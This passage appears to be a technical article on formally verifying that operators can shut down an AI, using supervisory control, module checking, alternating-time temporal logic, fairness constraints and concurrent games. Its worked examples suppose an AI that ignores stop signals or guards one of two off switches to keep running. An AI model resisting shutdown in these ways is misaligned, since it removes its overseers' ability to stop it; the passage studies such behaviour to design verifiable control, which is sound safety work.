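| Done1 | button | uncontrollable | Halt |
| BothDone | button | uncontrollable | Start |

A press in *Start* has no effect. The ordinary backward search begins with *Halt*, then adds *Done1*, *Start* and *BothDone*, so the system is nonblocking. But the system can reach *Halt* only if somebody presses the button between the two actions, and the generated code never handles a press at that point. In each cycle, the code first handles any uncontrollable events and then carries out controllable ones until none is left, so the second action immediately follows the first. A press after that returns the system to *Start*, so it never reaches *Halt*.

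ESCET's check detects this in five steps:

1. Find the states in which a controllable event is enabled. These are *Start* and *Done1*.
2. Take the remaining states, *BothDone* and *Halt*.
3. Search backwards from the marked states among these, which here means *Halt* alone. The search may follow a controllable event from any state, but an uncontrollable event only from the states in step 2. The only event that leads to *Halt* is the button in *Done1*, where the second action is enabled, so the search finds nothing else.
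4. Class as bad every state that the search missed, along with every state that can reach one of them by events of any kind. These are *Start*, *Done1* and *BothDone*.
5. Reject the system if an initial state is bad. *Start* is bad, so the system fails.

If we change the model so that the button leads to *Halt* from *BothDone* instead, the search finds *BothDone*, *Done1* and *Start* in turn, and the system passes. A program that runs an AI agent could have the original model's fault if it accepts a stop message only at a point where it always starts the next tool call first.

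Step 3 requires the path to end in a marked state where no controllable event is enabled. Eclipse has another example in which the two actions can occur in either order and the marked state lies between them. In one of those orders, the code would pass through the marked state and immediately take the other action. The check rejects this model, which is sensible for a stop button, because an AI about to take its next action has not stopped.

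This repair has no effect on the four-state example. Only one party can act in each state, so no state has both a controllable and an uncontrollable event. Suppose the operator's console is the controller and pressing is its only command. No command is enabled in *sent* or *received*, so the path may still use a lucky delivery and a compliant AI. The repair also changes nothing if the AI is the controller.

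The repair does matter for the AI made up of a worker and a stop handler, which both have a step available in *received*. If the worker's step is controllable and the handler's is not, the worker always goes first, and the check correctly rejects the system. But if the engineer labels both steps as controllable, the system passes, because the check lets the path use whichever step leads to shutdown. A scheduler that always picks the worker would still keep the AI running.

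The property also makes it harder to generate a supervisor, because Ware and Malik show that there may be no least restrictive one. Suppose a program can switch back and forth between two tasks, and a stop signal in either task would lead to *stopped*. Switching is a controllable event and is always enabled, so the stop signal never counts as a way to reach *stopped*. Disabling the switch in either direction fixes this. But each of the two resulting supervisors allows a switch that the other forbids, and a supervisor that allowed both would bring back the original fault.

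### Pruning the other side's choices

The restrictions so far limit which paths count but leave the computation tree unchanged. Module checking removes branches from the tree. In *Module Checking*, Kupferman and Vardi define a module as a model whose states are divided into system states, where the system makes the next move, and environment states, where an outside party does.

Each environment corresponds to a way of pruning the computation tree. All successors of a system state remain, but the environment may remove successors of an environment state as long as it leaves at least one, and it can choose differently each time the system returns to that state. A module satisfies a formula reactively if the formula holds in every tree this pruning can produce. Ordinary model checking checks only the tree in which the environment removes nothing.

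*On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) illustrates this with a cash machine. From its starting state, the machine can stay there or let a customer choose an operation. The customer then deposits money, withdraws money or checks the balance, and the machine returns to the start. In the full tree, EF put is true, where "put" means a deposit. But if the customers never want to deposit anything, every branch that leads to a deposit disappears. The module therefore does not satisfy EF put reactively.

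Pruning never removes the machine's own choices. The claim that a customer can always eventually choose an operation is therefore true in every pruned tree, because the machine always has the option of letting a customer choose. But the machine could also stay in its starting state forever and serve nobody.

This asymmetry matters for shutdown because, in module checking, the system is normally what engineers are designing and the environment is its users. If an engineer follows this convention and treats the AI as the system, pruning never removes the AI's option to comply. To find out whether stopping depends on the AI, the engineer has to model the AI as part of the environment.

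### What module checking costs

There are usually infinitely many pruned trees, since a single environment state with two successors is enough to produce them if the system keeps returning to it. *Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) proves that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Ordinary CTL model checking is P-complete, so it takes only polynomial time.

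Kupferman and Vardi prove hardness by using pruning to label a tree. They give each system state an extra successor, an environment state that leads to one state where a proposition q is true and another where q is false. The environment's pruning determines whether q is reachable through this successor, and that labels the original state. The pruned trees cover all possible labellings, so a module checker could determine whether at least one system satisfies a given CTL formula. That problem is EXPTIME-complete.

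The difficulty comes mainly from long formulas. Bozzelli and Murano (2017) note in *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL* Module Checking* that for a fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the module. Formulas that use only A need only the ordinary check. For EF and AG EF, Kupferman and Vardi give a linear-time method. It is the same backward search as for a game against an opponent who controls the line, with the environment as the opponent. The search adds a system state to the set if at least one of its successors is already there, and an environment state only if all of its successors are.

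The module satisfies EF stopped reactively if the search finds the initial state, and AG EF stopped if it finds every reachable state. Cost is therefore no reason to prefer the ordinary check for this requirement. (Although this search solves a game, Jamroga and Murano prove that module checking in general cannot be translated into standard strategic logic.)

### Whose choices to prune

For the stop button, the engineer can run this search several times, with different parties on the environment's side each time. The table shows whether AG EF stopped holds reactively in four versions of the example. In the last version, the AI can still ignore signals and the line can still lose them, but the operator also has a circuit breaker that leads from *run* to *stopped*.

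| Choices to prune | Original | Relay, lossy line | Relay, reliable line | Breaker in *run* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's | true | true | true | true |
| the AI's | false | true | true | true |
| the line's | false | false | true | true |
| the AI's and the line's | false | false | true | true |
| the operator's | false | false | false | false |

In the original example, pruning the AI's choices can remove every comply transition, which leaves the system M′ from the proof about linear-time logic. With the relay, the AI has no choices to prune, so AG EF stopped is true again. But the line now counts as part of the system, so the witness path can still rely on a lucky delivery.

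Whether pruning only the AI's choices is enough depends on why the line loses signals. Suppose each signal has at least some fixed chance of arriving, whatever happened before. If the model is finite and AG EF stopped holds with only the AI's choices pruned, the operator can then stop the system with probability 1 whatever the AI does. In each of their own states, the operator picks the move that brings the system closer to *stopped* in the order of the backward search. The AI cannot undo this progress, because the search adds an AI state only after adding all of that state's successors. Only a lost signal can undo it, and each signal has at least a fixed chance of arriving, so the argument for finite Markov chains applies. If somebody is jamming the line, this reasoning fails, and the engineer should prune the line's choices too.

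Pruning the line's choices can be too strict for ordinary noise. The result is "false" for the relay with a lossy line, even if the line delivers each signal with an independent probability of 90%, because the environment's possible behaviors include losing every signal and module checking cannot treat that outcome as improbable.

The version with the circuit breaker shows an advantage of module checking over progressive events. If using the breaker were the only progressive event, the system would fail the check, because the breaker is not available in *sent* or *received*. The system passes module checking with both the AI's and the line's choices pruned, because whatever the AI and the line do in those two states, the system either stops or returns to *run*, where the operator can use the breaker.

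Module checking also accepts the relay with a line that never loses more than two signals in a row, even though the response property is false there because the operator might give up. In module checking, the operator's moves are on the system's side, so it is enough that the operator can press again. (Pruning the operator's choices would bring the problem back. The last row of the table is false throughout because an operator who never does anything never stops the AI.)

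A module assigns each state, rather than each transition, to a side, so a power failure can count as the operator's move. In the earlier model with a useless button and a possible power failure in every state, the engineer prunes the choices of both the AI and the line. *Run* still belongs to the operator, so the transition from *run* to *stopped* counts as the operator's move, and the search adds *run* immediately. It then adds *received* and *sent*, since all of their successors are now in the set. AG EF stopped therefore holds reactively, although the operator can only wait for a power cut.

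The remedy is to add an environment state before *run*, in which the power either fails or stays on. An environment in which the power never fails then removes the failure transition, and the search finds only *stopped*. The engineer therefore has to check every system state for transitions that the system does not control before relying on a positive verdict.

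## Strategic quantifiers that name who can enforce stopping

In module checking, the model fixes which parties belong to the system and which to the environment, so an engineer has to change the model to ask about a different party. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur and colleagues introduced, moves that choice into the formula. Its path quantifiers, written ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, name a coalition C, which is a set of parties who choose their strategies together. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F stopped means that C has strategies that reach *stopped* whatever everyone else does.

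Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) explain the appeal of strategic quantifiers in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*. LTL and CTL describe how a system may evolve, but when it contains autonomous agents, human or artificial, people usually want to know who can direct it.

### Models that record moves

ATL needs a model that shows who does what. Alur and colleagues use concurrent game structures, which consist of:

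- a finite set of players, who represent parts of the system and its environment
- a finite set of states, each labelled with the propositions that are true in it
- for every player in every state, a list of at least one available move
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of moves, one from each player

A player with nothing to decide has exactly one move. In the stop-button example, the players are the operator, the environment and the AI. The operator has two moves in *run*, the environment has two in *sent* and the AI has two in *received*. This gives seven combinations, two for each of those states and one for *stopped*, and they correspond to the seven rows of the table that introduced the example. Since only one player has a real choice in each state, the structure is turn-based. (The definition also allows several players to choose at once, which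 brings complications of its own.)

The structure records moves instead of labelling transitions, so it can represent two parties who can each cause the same transition. A power failure in *run* becomes a second move for the environment in that state. If the environment makes that move, the system goes from *run* to *stopped*, and the transition is no longer attributed to the operator, as it was in the module.

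*On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (Guelev, 2025) derives an ordinary transition relation R from such a structure. A pair (s, t) belongs to R if some combination of all the players' moves leads from s to t, so R does not record which player made which move.

A strategy for a player is a function that takes the history, meaning the sequence of states so far, and returns one of the player's available moves in the last of them. Once the members of C have chosen their strategies, the outcome set from a state s contains every path from s that can still occur. At each step of such a path, the members make the moves that their strategies prescribe and the others make any moves they like. Then:

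- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p holds in s if the members of C have strategies such that every path in the outcome set from s reaches a state where p holds.

For example, suppose the relay is in place and the operator's strategy is to press whenever the system is in *run*. The outcome set from *run* includes the path on which the environment loses every signal, so this strategy does not establish ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped. If the environment joins the coalition and always delivers the signal, the outcome set contains only the path *run*, *sent*, *received*, *stopped*, so ⟨⟨operator, environment⟩⟩F stopped is true.

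### E and A as the two extreme coalitions

When the coalition includes every player, their strategies together determine exactly one path. So if this coalition can reach *stopped*, some path leads there. Conversely, if some path leads to *stopped*, each player can adopt the strategy of making their own moves along it. E is therefore the quantifier for the coalition of all players.

The empty coalition has no strategies to choose, so its outcome set contains every path, and its quantifier is A. Written out in full, AG EF stopped becomes

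⟨⟨ ⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator, environment, AI⟩⟩F stopped

which lists the AI among the parties whose help the requirement may use.

Three parties can form eight coalitions, so EF stopped and AF stopped are two of eight possible claims. A coalition never loses an ability by gaining a member, because the old members can keep using strategies that already work whatever the new member does. EF stopped is therefore the weakest of the eight claims and AF stopped the strongest. An ordinary transition system has one player and so only two coalitions, and Alur and colleagues show that ATL is then identical to CTL.

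The meaning of E also depends on which players are in the model. In the railway example of Alur and colleagues, one requirement is that the train and the gate controller can cooperate to get the train through the gate. EF expresses this when they are the only two players. With a third player it no longer does, because EF also holds when they need the third player's help. The same could happen to a model of a stop button. While the model contains only the operator's choices, EF stopped means that the operator can stop the system. If a colleague later adds the AI's choices, the same formula can hold even if the operator needs the AI's help to stop it.

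ATL can also distinguish the two-state systems that no CTL formula can. If the AI decides whether to stop, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F stopped is true in *run* and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is false. If an operator can pull the plug, these truth values are reversed. If the system stops only when the power fails, both formulas are false and ⟨⟨environment⟩⟩F stopped is true.

### Collaborative and adversarial possibility

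For the memory system of the Gigamax computer, where engineers had required AG (EF read ∧ EF write), Alur and colleagues propose

AG (⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write)

Here a is the processor that needs access. The original formula expressed only "collaborative possibility", while this one requires that a can read and write no matter what the other processors do, which Alur and colleagues call "adversarial possibility".

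EF read and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read can have different truth values when another processor holds the cell and may release or keep it. EF read is true because that processor may release the cell, but ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read is false because that processor may keep the cell. An AI that may obey or ignore a stop signal is in the same position as the processor that holds the cell.

It is less clear whether engineers should demand adversarial possibility in a memory system, since the other processors follow a protocol and do not try to lock processor a out. (Weaker assumptions about the other parties are possible.) But the demand seems natural when the other party is an AI that might not cooperate.

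### Searching backwards for a coalition

To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F stopped, a program runs the backward search with a rule that depends on C. The search adds a state if the members of C have moves there that put the next state in the current set, whatever moves the others make. In a turn-based structure, this reduces to two cases:

- If the player whose turn it is belongs to C, the search adds the state when at least one of its successors is in the set.
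- If that player is outside C, the search adds the state when all of its successors are in the set.

The search finds exactly the states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F stopped is true. If C includes everyone, only the first case applies, and the search is the same as the one for EF stopped. If C is empty, only the second case applies, and the search is the same as the one for AF stopped.

In the original example, the search for the coalition of operator and environment starts with *stopped* and then checks *received*. The AI moves at *received* and is outside the coalition, so *received* can be added only if both its successors are already in the set. The AI can go to *run* instead of complying, and *run* is not in the set, so the search ends without adding anything. For the coalition of environment and AI, the search adds *received*, because the AI can comply, and then *sent*, because the environment can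 deliver. It does not add *run*, because the operator can wait forever.

The table gives the result for every coalition in three versions of the system. The third is the version with three copies each of *run* and *sent*, in which the line never loses more than two signals in a row.

| Coalition | Original | Relay, lossy line | Relay, at most two losses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | stopped | stopped, received | stopped, received, sent after two losses |
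| AI | stopped, received | stopped, received | stopped, received, sent after two losses |
| environment | stopped | stopped, received, sent | all except the copies of *run* |
| operator | stopped | stopped, received | all |
| environment, AI | stopped, received, sent | stopped, received, sent | all except the copies of *run* |
| operator, AI | stopped, received | stopped, received | all |
| operator, environment | stopped | all | all |
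| all three | all | all | all |

In the original version, only the coalition of all three can enforce stopping from *run*. With the relay, the operator and the environment can enforce it together, and the AI's help makes no difference. If there are at most two losses in a row, the operator can enforce it alone.

The operator's search in the third version shows how a limit on losses helps. The search first adds *received*, where the relay leaves only one way out. It then adds the state *sent* after two losses, because the line must deliver from there. The operator can reach that state by pressing, so the search adds *run* after two losses. Now it can add *sent* after one loss, since a delivery leads to *received* and a loss leads to a state already in the set. In the same way, the search works back to the start.

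The search also yields the strategy. When the program adds a state where a member of C moves, it records a move that leads from that state into the set. Here it records "press" for every copy of *run*. The operator needs to remember only the current state, and Alur and colleagues note that strategies without memory are always enough for goals of this kind in finite structures.

Agents may need memory to enforce a goal that recurs. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, describes two warehouse robots that carry a pallet together from one of two loading bays. They succeed if they choose the same bay and other traffic doesn't block the aisle. A safety controller clears a blocked aisle before the next attempt, so the traffic can delay a delivery but not prevent it. The robots can therefore enforce a delivery together, but neither can alone. If they have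 to keep serving both bays, they can't make the same choice every time they are in a given state, and must remember which bay they served last.

### The strengthened requirement

A requirement that the operator can always stop the system is

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped

The requirement is that in every state the system can reach, the operator has a strategy that leads to *stopped*, whatever the environment and the AI do. A program checks this by running the operator's search and testing whether the search has found every reachable state. The requirement is false in the original example and in the version with the relay and an unreliable line. It is true when the line loses at most two signals in a row. It is also true when the AI can ignore every signal but the operator has a circuit breaker in *run*.

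⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is true if the operator can stop the AI by playing as well as possible from now on. Adding AG requires this to hold after every earlier choice the operator might have made, including mistakes. Suppose the operator of the version with at most two losses can also move the AI from *run* to a remote server that the relay doesn't reach. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is still true in *run*, because the operator can press the button instead. But AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is false, because nothing can stop the AI after it moves to the server.

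It might seem reasonable to demand only that a careful operator can keep the ability to stop the system:

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped

However, this is equivalent to ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped when no transition leads out of *stopped*. An operator who follows a winning strategy passes only through states from which the rest of that strategy still wins, and so never loses the ability to force a stop. The operator can therefore meet the weaker demand by shutting the AI down immediately. Meeting it does not show that the operator could let the AI work for a day and still stop it in the evening.

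An operator can also satisfy ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped without having any influence. If a timer cuts the AI's power after an hour, every path leads to *stopped*. The empty coalition can then enforce stopping, and so can every other coalition, including an operator with no button. This may be acceptable in a safety requirement, but it isn't control. Alur and colleagues have a formula for the railway crossing that suggests a remedy. It requires that the train can always bring about a request on which the controller then decides, and it expresses "decides" with two claims: the controller can enforce a grant, and the controller can enforce that no grant ever comes. For the stop button, the corresponding pair is

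⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬stopped

Both parts are true in *run* when the line loses at most two signals in a row, because the operator can press until the AI stops or never press. With the timer, the second part is false.

### Why the guarantee survives in a larger system

A component that satisfies an EF formula may be part of a system that doesn't. By contrast, Alur and colleagues state that if a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p, so does every composite system that contains a.

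The difference comes from how the other components enter the model. When an engineer checks component a by itself, the environment is a second player that may do anything. In the composite system, other components take over part of the environment's role, and each does only some of what the environment could have done. A strategy that wins against everything the environment could do also wins against this smaller set of behaviours.

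An AI passed the check for EF stopped on a test bench, but ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped would have been false there, because a harness that can supply any signal can also withhold the stop signal. If the engineer had checked the second formula, she would have learned before the company installed the AI that stopping depended on the harness sending that signal.

The argument requires the environment in the check to allow everything that the real one can do. If engineers verify the relay with a line that loses at most two signals in a row, and the real network sometimes loses all of them, the guarantee doesn't carry over. The argument also requires that the larger system not change the coalition's own moves. If the company puts the stop button on a screen that the AI controls, pressing it is no longer a move the operator can make alone.

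*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) uses this reasoning to save work by checking one agent at a time against a simplified model of everything around it. The simplified model may do more than the real surroundings can, so a strategy that succeeds there also succeeds in the full system. A tool called *STV+AGR* (2022) builds these models automatically from the modules closest to the agent, and its test cases include a simple voting system.

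In an approximate model, whether to include a doubtful move should therefore depend on whose move it is. An engineer can trust a positive verdict on ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped if the model includes every move that the AI and the environment might have, but only those operator moves that certainly exist. In modal transition systems, these are may-transitions for the AI and the environment, and must-transitions for the operator. The outer AG has to cover every state the system might reach, so for that part the engineer must also include the operator's doubtful moves.

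### Fairness that a particular player owes

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is false with the relay and an ordinary noisy line, because the line might lose every signal. ATL can exclude such runs with fairness constraints. Each constraint consists of a player and, for each state, a possibly empty set of that player's moves. Under strong fairness, if the run visits states with a nonempty set infinitely often, the player must make one of the listed moves infinitely often.

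In Fair ATL, the version of the logic with these constraints, a coalition's members may use only strategies that respect their own constraints whatever the other players do. But they have to succeed only on paths where the other players respect theirs.

Alur and colleagues illustrate this with the railway crossing, where the controller may deny every request. If the controller is under a strong fairness constraint toward granting requests, the train has a strategy of requesting until it gets a grant and then entering. Weak fairness isn't enough, because each denial leaves the train outside without a pending request. The controller then has nothing to grant at infinitely many moments, so it can deny every request without violating the constraint.

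The relay behaves the same way. With a strong fairness constraint on the environment's delivery of signals, the operator can enforce stopping by pressing whenever possible. With a weak constraint, the operator can't, because each lost signal returns the system to *run*, where there is no signal to deliver.

Constraining the operator helps the other parties enforce stopping. In the relay version, the environment alone can enforce stopping if the operator must be weakly fair toward pressing. Pressing is available while the system stays in *run*, so the operator must eventually press, and the environment then delivers the signal.

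In the original example, the operator can enforce stopping alone if the environment has a strong fairness constraint toward delivering and the AI has one toward complying. Giving a party such a constraint has the same effect here as adding that party to the coalition. But the formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped names only the operator, so someone who reads it without the list of constraints won't see that the verdict depends on the AI. Unlike ordinary fairness assumptions, each constraint names the party it relies on, so the engineer can check whether the AI is on the list.

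When one of the players is a scheduler, Alur and colleagues require it to select every other player infinitely often. In the AI that consists of a worker and a stop handler, a scheduler could meet this requirement by always selecting the worker in *received* and selecting the handler only in *run*, where the handler has nothing to do. The handler would then get infinitely many turns without ever stopping the AI, so the engineer has to add a strong fairness constraint on selecting the handler in *received*.

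### The cost of checking

Alur and colleagues express the complexity of a check in terms of the number m of transitions, the length ℓ of the formula and the number w of fairness constraints. The number m counts every combination of moves in every state.

| Problem | Complexity class | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| ATL without fairness | PTIME-complete | proportional to m · ℓ |
| ATL with weak fairness | PTIME-complete | proportional to m² · w³ · ℓ |
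| ATL with strong fairness | PSPACE-complete | m to a power that grows with w, times ℓ |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | doubly exponential in ℓ |

For a turn-based system without fairness constraints, replacing EF stopped with ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped keeps the running time linear, although the two checks differ slightly in theory. Checking a fixed CTL formula takes very little memory, because finding one path is enough. Checking what a coalition can enforce is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, even for one fixed formula, because at some states every branch has to succeed.

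Strong fairness takes a lot of computation in general, but the problem stays polynomial if the number of constraints has a fixed limit, and the relay needs only one constraint.

ATL* allows any linear-time formula after the quantifier, where ATL allows a single temporal operator. It can therefore state fairness conditions inside the formula. For the relay, one could write

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩((GF sent → GF received) → F stopped)

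which means that the operator can make the system stop provided that, if signals go out infinitely often, they also arrive infinitely often. Conditions about the operator need more care. The linear-time formula GF sent → F stopped was a sensible requirement when it had to hold on every path. But ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(GF sent → F stopped) is true even if the AI ignores every signal, because the operator can satisfy it by never pressing.

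The linear running time also depends on a complete list of the transitions. If ten players choose simultaneously and each has two moves, a single state has 1,024 combinations. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) notes that the original definition didn't specify how to write the transition table. According to *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013), checking is polynomial only if the number of agents is fixed and the model lists all its parts explicitly. For models written in reactive modules, a compact language, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. The running example avoids the large number of combinations because it is turn-based, so its number of transitions is at most the square of the number of states. A realistic model of an AI system would probably be too large to list, which is usually also true when checking CTL.

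### Tools

MOCHA was the first model checker for ATL. In *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*, Hausmann, Humml and colleagues (2025) believe MOCHA is no longer available and regard MCMAS as the state of the art. MCMAS is open source, supports ATL and basic fairness conditions, and can produce counterexamples and witnesses. It represents sets of states by formulas instead of listing the states one by one. MCMAS also outputs a strategy when a coalition has one, so *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses it as a planner. For a stop button, such a strategy could serve as a draft of the operator's instructions.

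Hausmann and colleagues extended another tool, COOL, to a more expressive logic that includes ATL*. COOL can compute in advance which sets of next states each coalition can force. In *sent*, for example, the environment can force the next state to be *received* or force it to be *run*, while the operator can only be sure that it will be one of the two. Each step of the search then looks up these sets. In their experiments on large systems, this often saved more time than the preparation took. MCMAS did better on systems with a compact description.

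*ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool specifically for ATL* and tests it on a model of an attacker and several defenders in a computer network. *VITAMIN* (2024) is a framework that keeps logics and models separate so that users can combine them freely, and it can check ATL on concurrent game structures.

These tools treat a lost signal as something that the environment may do every time. When the loss rate is known, an engineer can use a probabilistic version of ATL. In the notation of Kurpiewski and colleagues, a superscript on the quantifier sets the required probability, so that

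⟨⟨operator⟩⟩^(≥0.99) F stopped

means that the operator has a strategy under which the system stops with probability at least 0.99, whatever strategies the others use. With the relay and a line that delivers each signal with an independent probability of 0.9, this is true, and it remains true if we raise the threshold to 1. In the original example it is false for every threshold above 0, because the AI can ignore every signal.

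PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, checks formulas of this kind on games with chance moves and can generate the strategies. Its developers released version 3.2.2 in January 2026.

Kurpiewski and colleagues apply probabilistic ATL to Perun, a rocket built by the Polish company SpaceForest to carry experiments to altitudes of up to 150 kilometres. Wind and other disturbances can push the rocket towards places where it must not land, and an emergency procedure can then shut off the engine. The researchers ask, among other things, whether the flight control system can guarantee, with at least a given probability, that the rocket stays within safe bounds. In their model, the weather varies randomly, and the flight control system is the player whose strategy must respond to it.

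## Why "the AI cannot prevent it" differs from "the operator can enforce it"

The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped requires one operator strategy that works against everything the other parties might do. A developer might instead assure us that the AI has no way to prevent shutdown. That claim puts the quantifiers in a different order, though it sounds much the same. Suppose for simplicity that the line is reliable, so only the operator and the AI have choices.

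- The operator can enforce stopping if some operator strategy leads to *stopped* against every AI strategy.
- The AI cannot prevent stopping if for every AI strategy there is some operator strategy that leads to *stopped*.

In ATL, the claim that the AI cannot prevent shutdown is ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ¬stopped, which means that the AI has no strategy that keeps the system running forever. Even if this is true, the operator may need a different strategy for each AI strategy, and so may need to know what the AI is going to do. If the operator can enforce shutdown, then the AI cannot prevent it, since a strategy that works against every AI strategy works against each of them. Alur and colleagues point out that the converse can fail.

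### When the two claims agree

The claims agree if the parties take turns and everyone can see the whole state. Suppose the operator's backward search has ended without adding some state s. If the operator moves in s, no successor of s is in the final set, because one would have been enough for the search to add s. If another party moves in s, at least one successor is outside the set, because otherwise the search would have added s. The other parties can therefore keep the system from ever reaching *stopped* by always choosing successors outside the set.

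From every state, either the operator can enforce stopping or the other parties can prevent it. A game is determined if one side or the other has a winning strategy from every state. In the original four-state example, the AI can prevent stopping by ignoring every signal.

Determinacy holds for far more goals than reaching a state. *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) cites Martin's theorem that every turn-based game with a Borel goal is determined. *Positional ω-regular languages* (2024) notes that Borel goals include all ω-regular goals, which cover everything that a linear-time formula such as GF sent → F stopped can express.

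Determinacy also explains why module checking and ATL agree about shutdown. Module checking poses the "cannot prevent" question. If the AI and the line are on the environment's side, AG EF stopped holds reactively when no pruning of their choices removes the last path to *stopped* from any remaining state. The ATL formula AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped poses the "can enforce" question. On a turn-based model, the two verdicts are always the same:

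- If the operator can enforce stopping from every reachable state, then the operator's strategy still produces a path to *stopped* in every pruned tree, so the module passes.
- If the operator can't enforce stopping from some reachable state s, then a pruning can keep every choice on the way to s, and after s keep only the successors that the search did not find. No path leads from s to *stopped* in that tree, so the module fails.

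### Where module checking and ATL part ways

This agreement does not hold for every formula. *Module Checking of Pushdown Multi-Agent Systems* (Bozzelli, Murano and Peron, 2020) describes a long-standing belief that module checking was just a special case of ATL. The much higher computational complexity of module checking should have raised doubts. Jamroga and Murano proved the belief false and traced the difference to two features of pruning.

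First, pruning is irrevocable. It fixes the environment's behaviour before anyone evaluates the formula, so every quantifier applies to the same pruned tree. In ATL, however, a quantifier nested inside another applies to the original model again.

Suppose the operator starts the AI on one of two servers, and the AI then decides whether to stop. A second system is the same but has only one server. Consider the formula AX EX stopped ∨ AX EX ¬stopped, where AX means "in every next state". It is true if stopping remains possible on every server or running remains possible on every server. With one server, any pruning must leave the AI at least one of its two options, so the formula holds reactively. With two servers, a pruning can leave only stopping on the first and only running on the second, so the formula does not hold reactively. This is one of Jamroga and Murano's examples with servers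 added. No ATL formula can distinguish the two systems, because both servers offer the AI the same options.

For shutdown, whether strategies are revocable matters in two formulas that an engineer might well write:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Revocable (ATL) | Irrevocable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped | the AI can behave so that the operator can always stop it | false | true |
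| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G(¬stopped ∧ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped) | the operator can let the AI run forever and still be able to stop it at any time | true | false |

The verdicts in the first row are for the original example with a reliable line. In ATL, the inner quantifier requires the operator to succeed against every possible AI behaviour, including ignoring the signal, even though the AI chose its strategy in order to be stoppable. A strategy of always complying is therefore not enough to satisfy the formula, although it seems to be. Jamroga and Murano illustrate the same problem using an operating system that should always give a process access to a printer.

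The second row is for the version with the relay and at most two lost signals in a row. Strategies in ATL are revocable, so an operator who has waited so far can still press the button. If strategies are irrevocable, an operator who commits to keeping the AI running cannot stop it later. An engineer may therefore want irrevocable strategies for an AI whose training has fixed its behaviour, and revocable ones for a person who has to be free to intervene.

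Pruning can also be nondeterministic, leaving several moves open after a history where a strategy in ATL picks one. Suppose one AI decides now whether it will stop in two steps, and another makes that decision only after the next step. The formula AX(AX stopped ∨ AX ¬stopped) is true when, after one step, it is already settled whether the AI will be stopped at the following step. If each AI follows a deterministic strategy, the formula is true of both. Module checking also considers a pruning in which the second AI keeps both options open, and there the formula is false.

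Jamroga and Murano show that a version of ATL can express module checking exactly if its strategies are irrevocable and can leave several options open. Neither feature affects AG EF *stopped* on a turn-based model. The environment can choose differently at each node of the tree, so its choices before reaching a bad state don't restrict it afterwards. Keeping extra options open would only give the operator more paths to *stopped*.

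### Two switches and one guard

This agreement depends on the players taking turns. Suppose an AI has two off switches and can guard only one at a time. In each round, the operator tries one switch while the AI guards one, and neither sees the other's choice before choosing.

| | AI guards switch 1 | AI guards switch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator tries switch 1 | run | stopped |
| Operator tries switch 2 | stopped | run |

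de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, describe essentially the same game with a snowball and two windows.

A deterministic operator strategy fixes in advance which switch the operator tries in each round, so some AI strategy guards that switch every time. The operator therefore cannot enforce stopping. But a deterministic AI strategy also fixes which switch the AI guards, so some operator strategy tries the other one. So the AI cannot prevent stopping either. Both ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped and ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ¬stopped are false, and the game is not determined.

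An engineer who prefers a turn-based model has to decide who moves first in each round, and this settles the verdict:

| Order of moves | Can the operator enforce stopping? | Can the AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| operator first, and the AI sees the choice | no | yes |
| AI first, and the operator sees the choice | yes | no |
| both at once | no | no |

A game with simultaneous moves can still be determined. Bordais and colleagues give a test that an engineer can apply separately to each state's table of moves. The engineer marks each possible next state as a win for one side or the other. If every way of marking them gives the row player a row of wins or the column player a column of wins, the table is determined. If every table in a game passes, the game is determined for any Borel goal. For example, suppose the operator either cuts the power, which leads to *stopped* whatever the AI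 does, or leaves it on, in which case the AI chooses between working and pausing. This table passes. The two-switch table fails, because marking *stopped* as a win for the operator leaves one win and one loss in every row and column.

### Tossing a coin

The operator can do much better by tossing a fair coin each round to pick the switch. Whatever the AI does, it then guards the wrong switch with probability 1/2 in each round. The chance that the AI is still running after n rounds is 2^(−n), which is about one in a thousand after ten rounds, and the mean number of rounds until shutdown is 2.

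The coin doesn't have to be fair. If the operator tries switch 1 with probability 0.9, the AI does best by always guarding that switch, and the operator still succeeds with probability 0.1 in each round. The system therefore stops with probability 1, after at most ten rounds on average.

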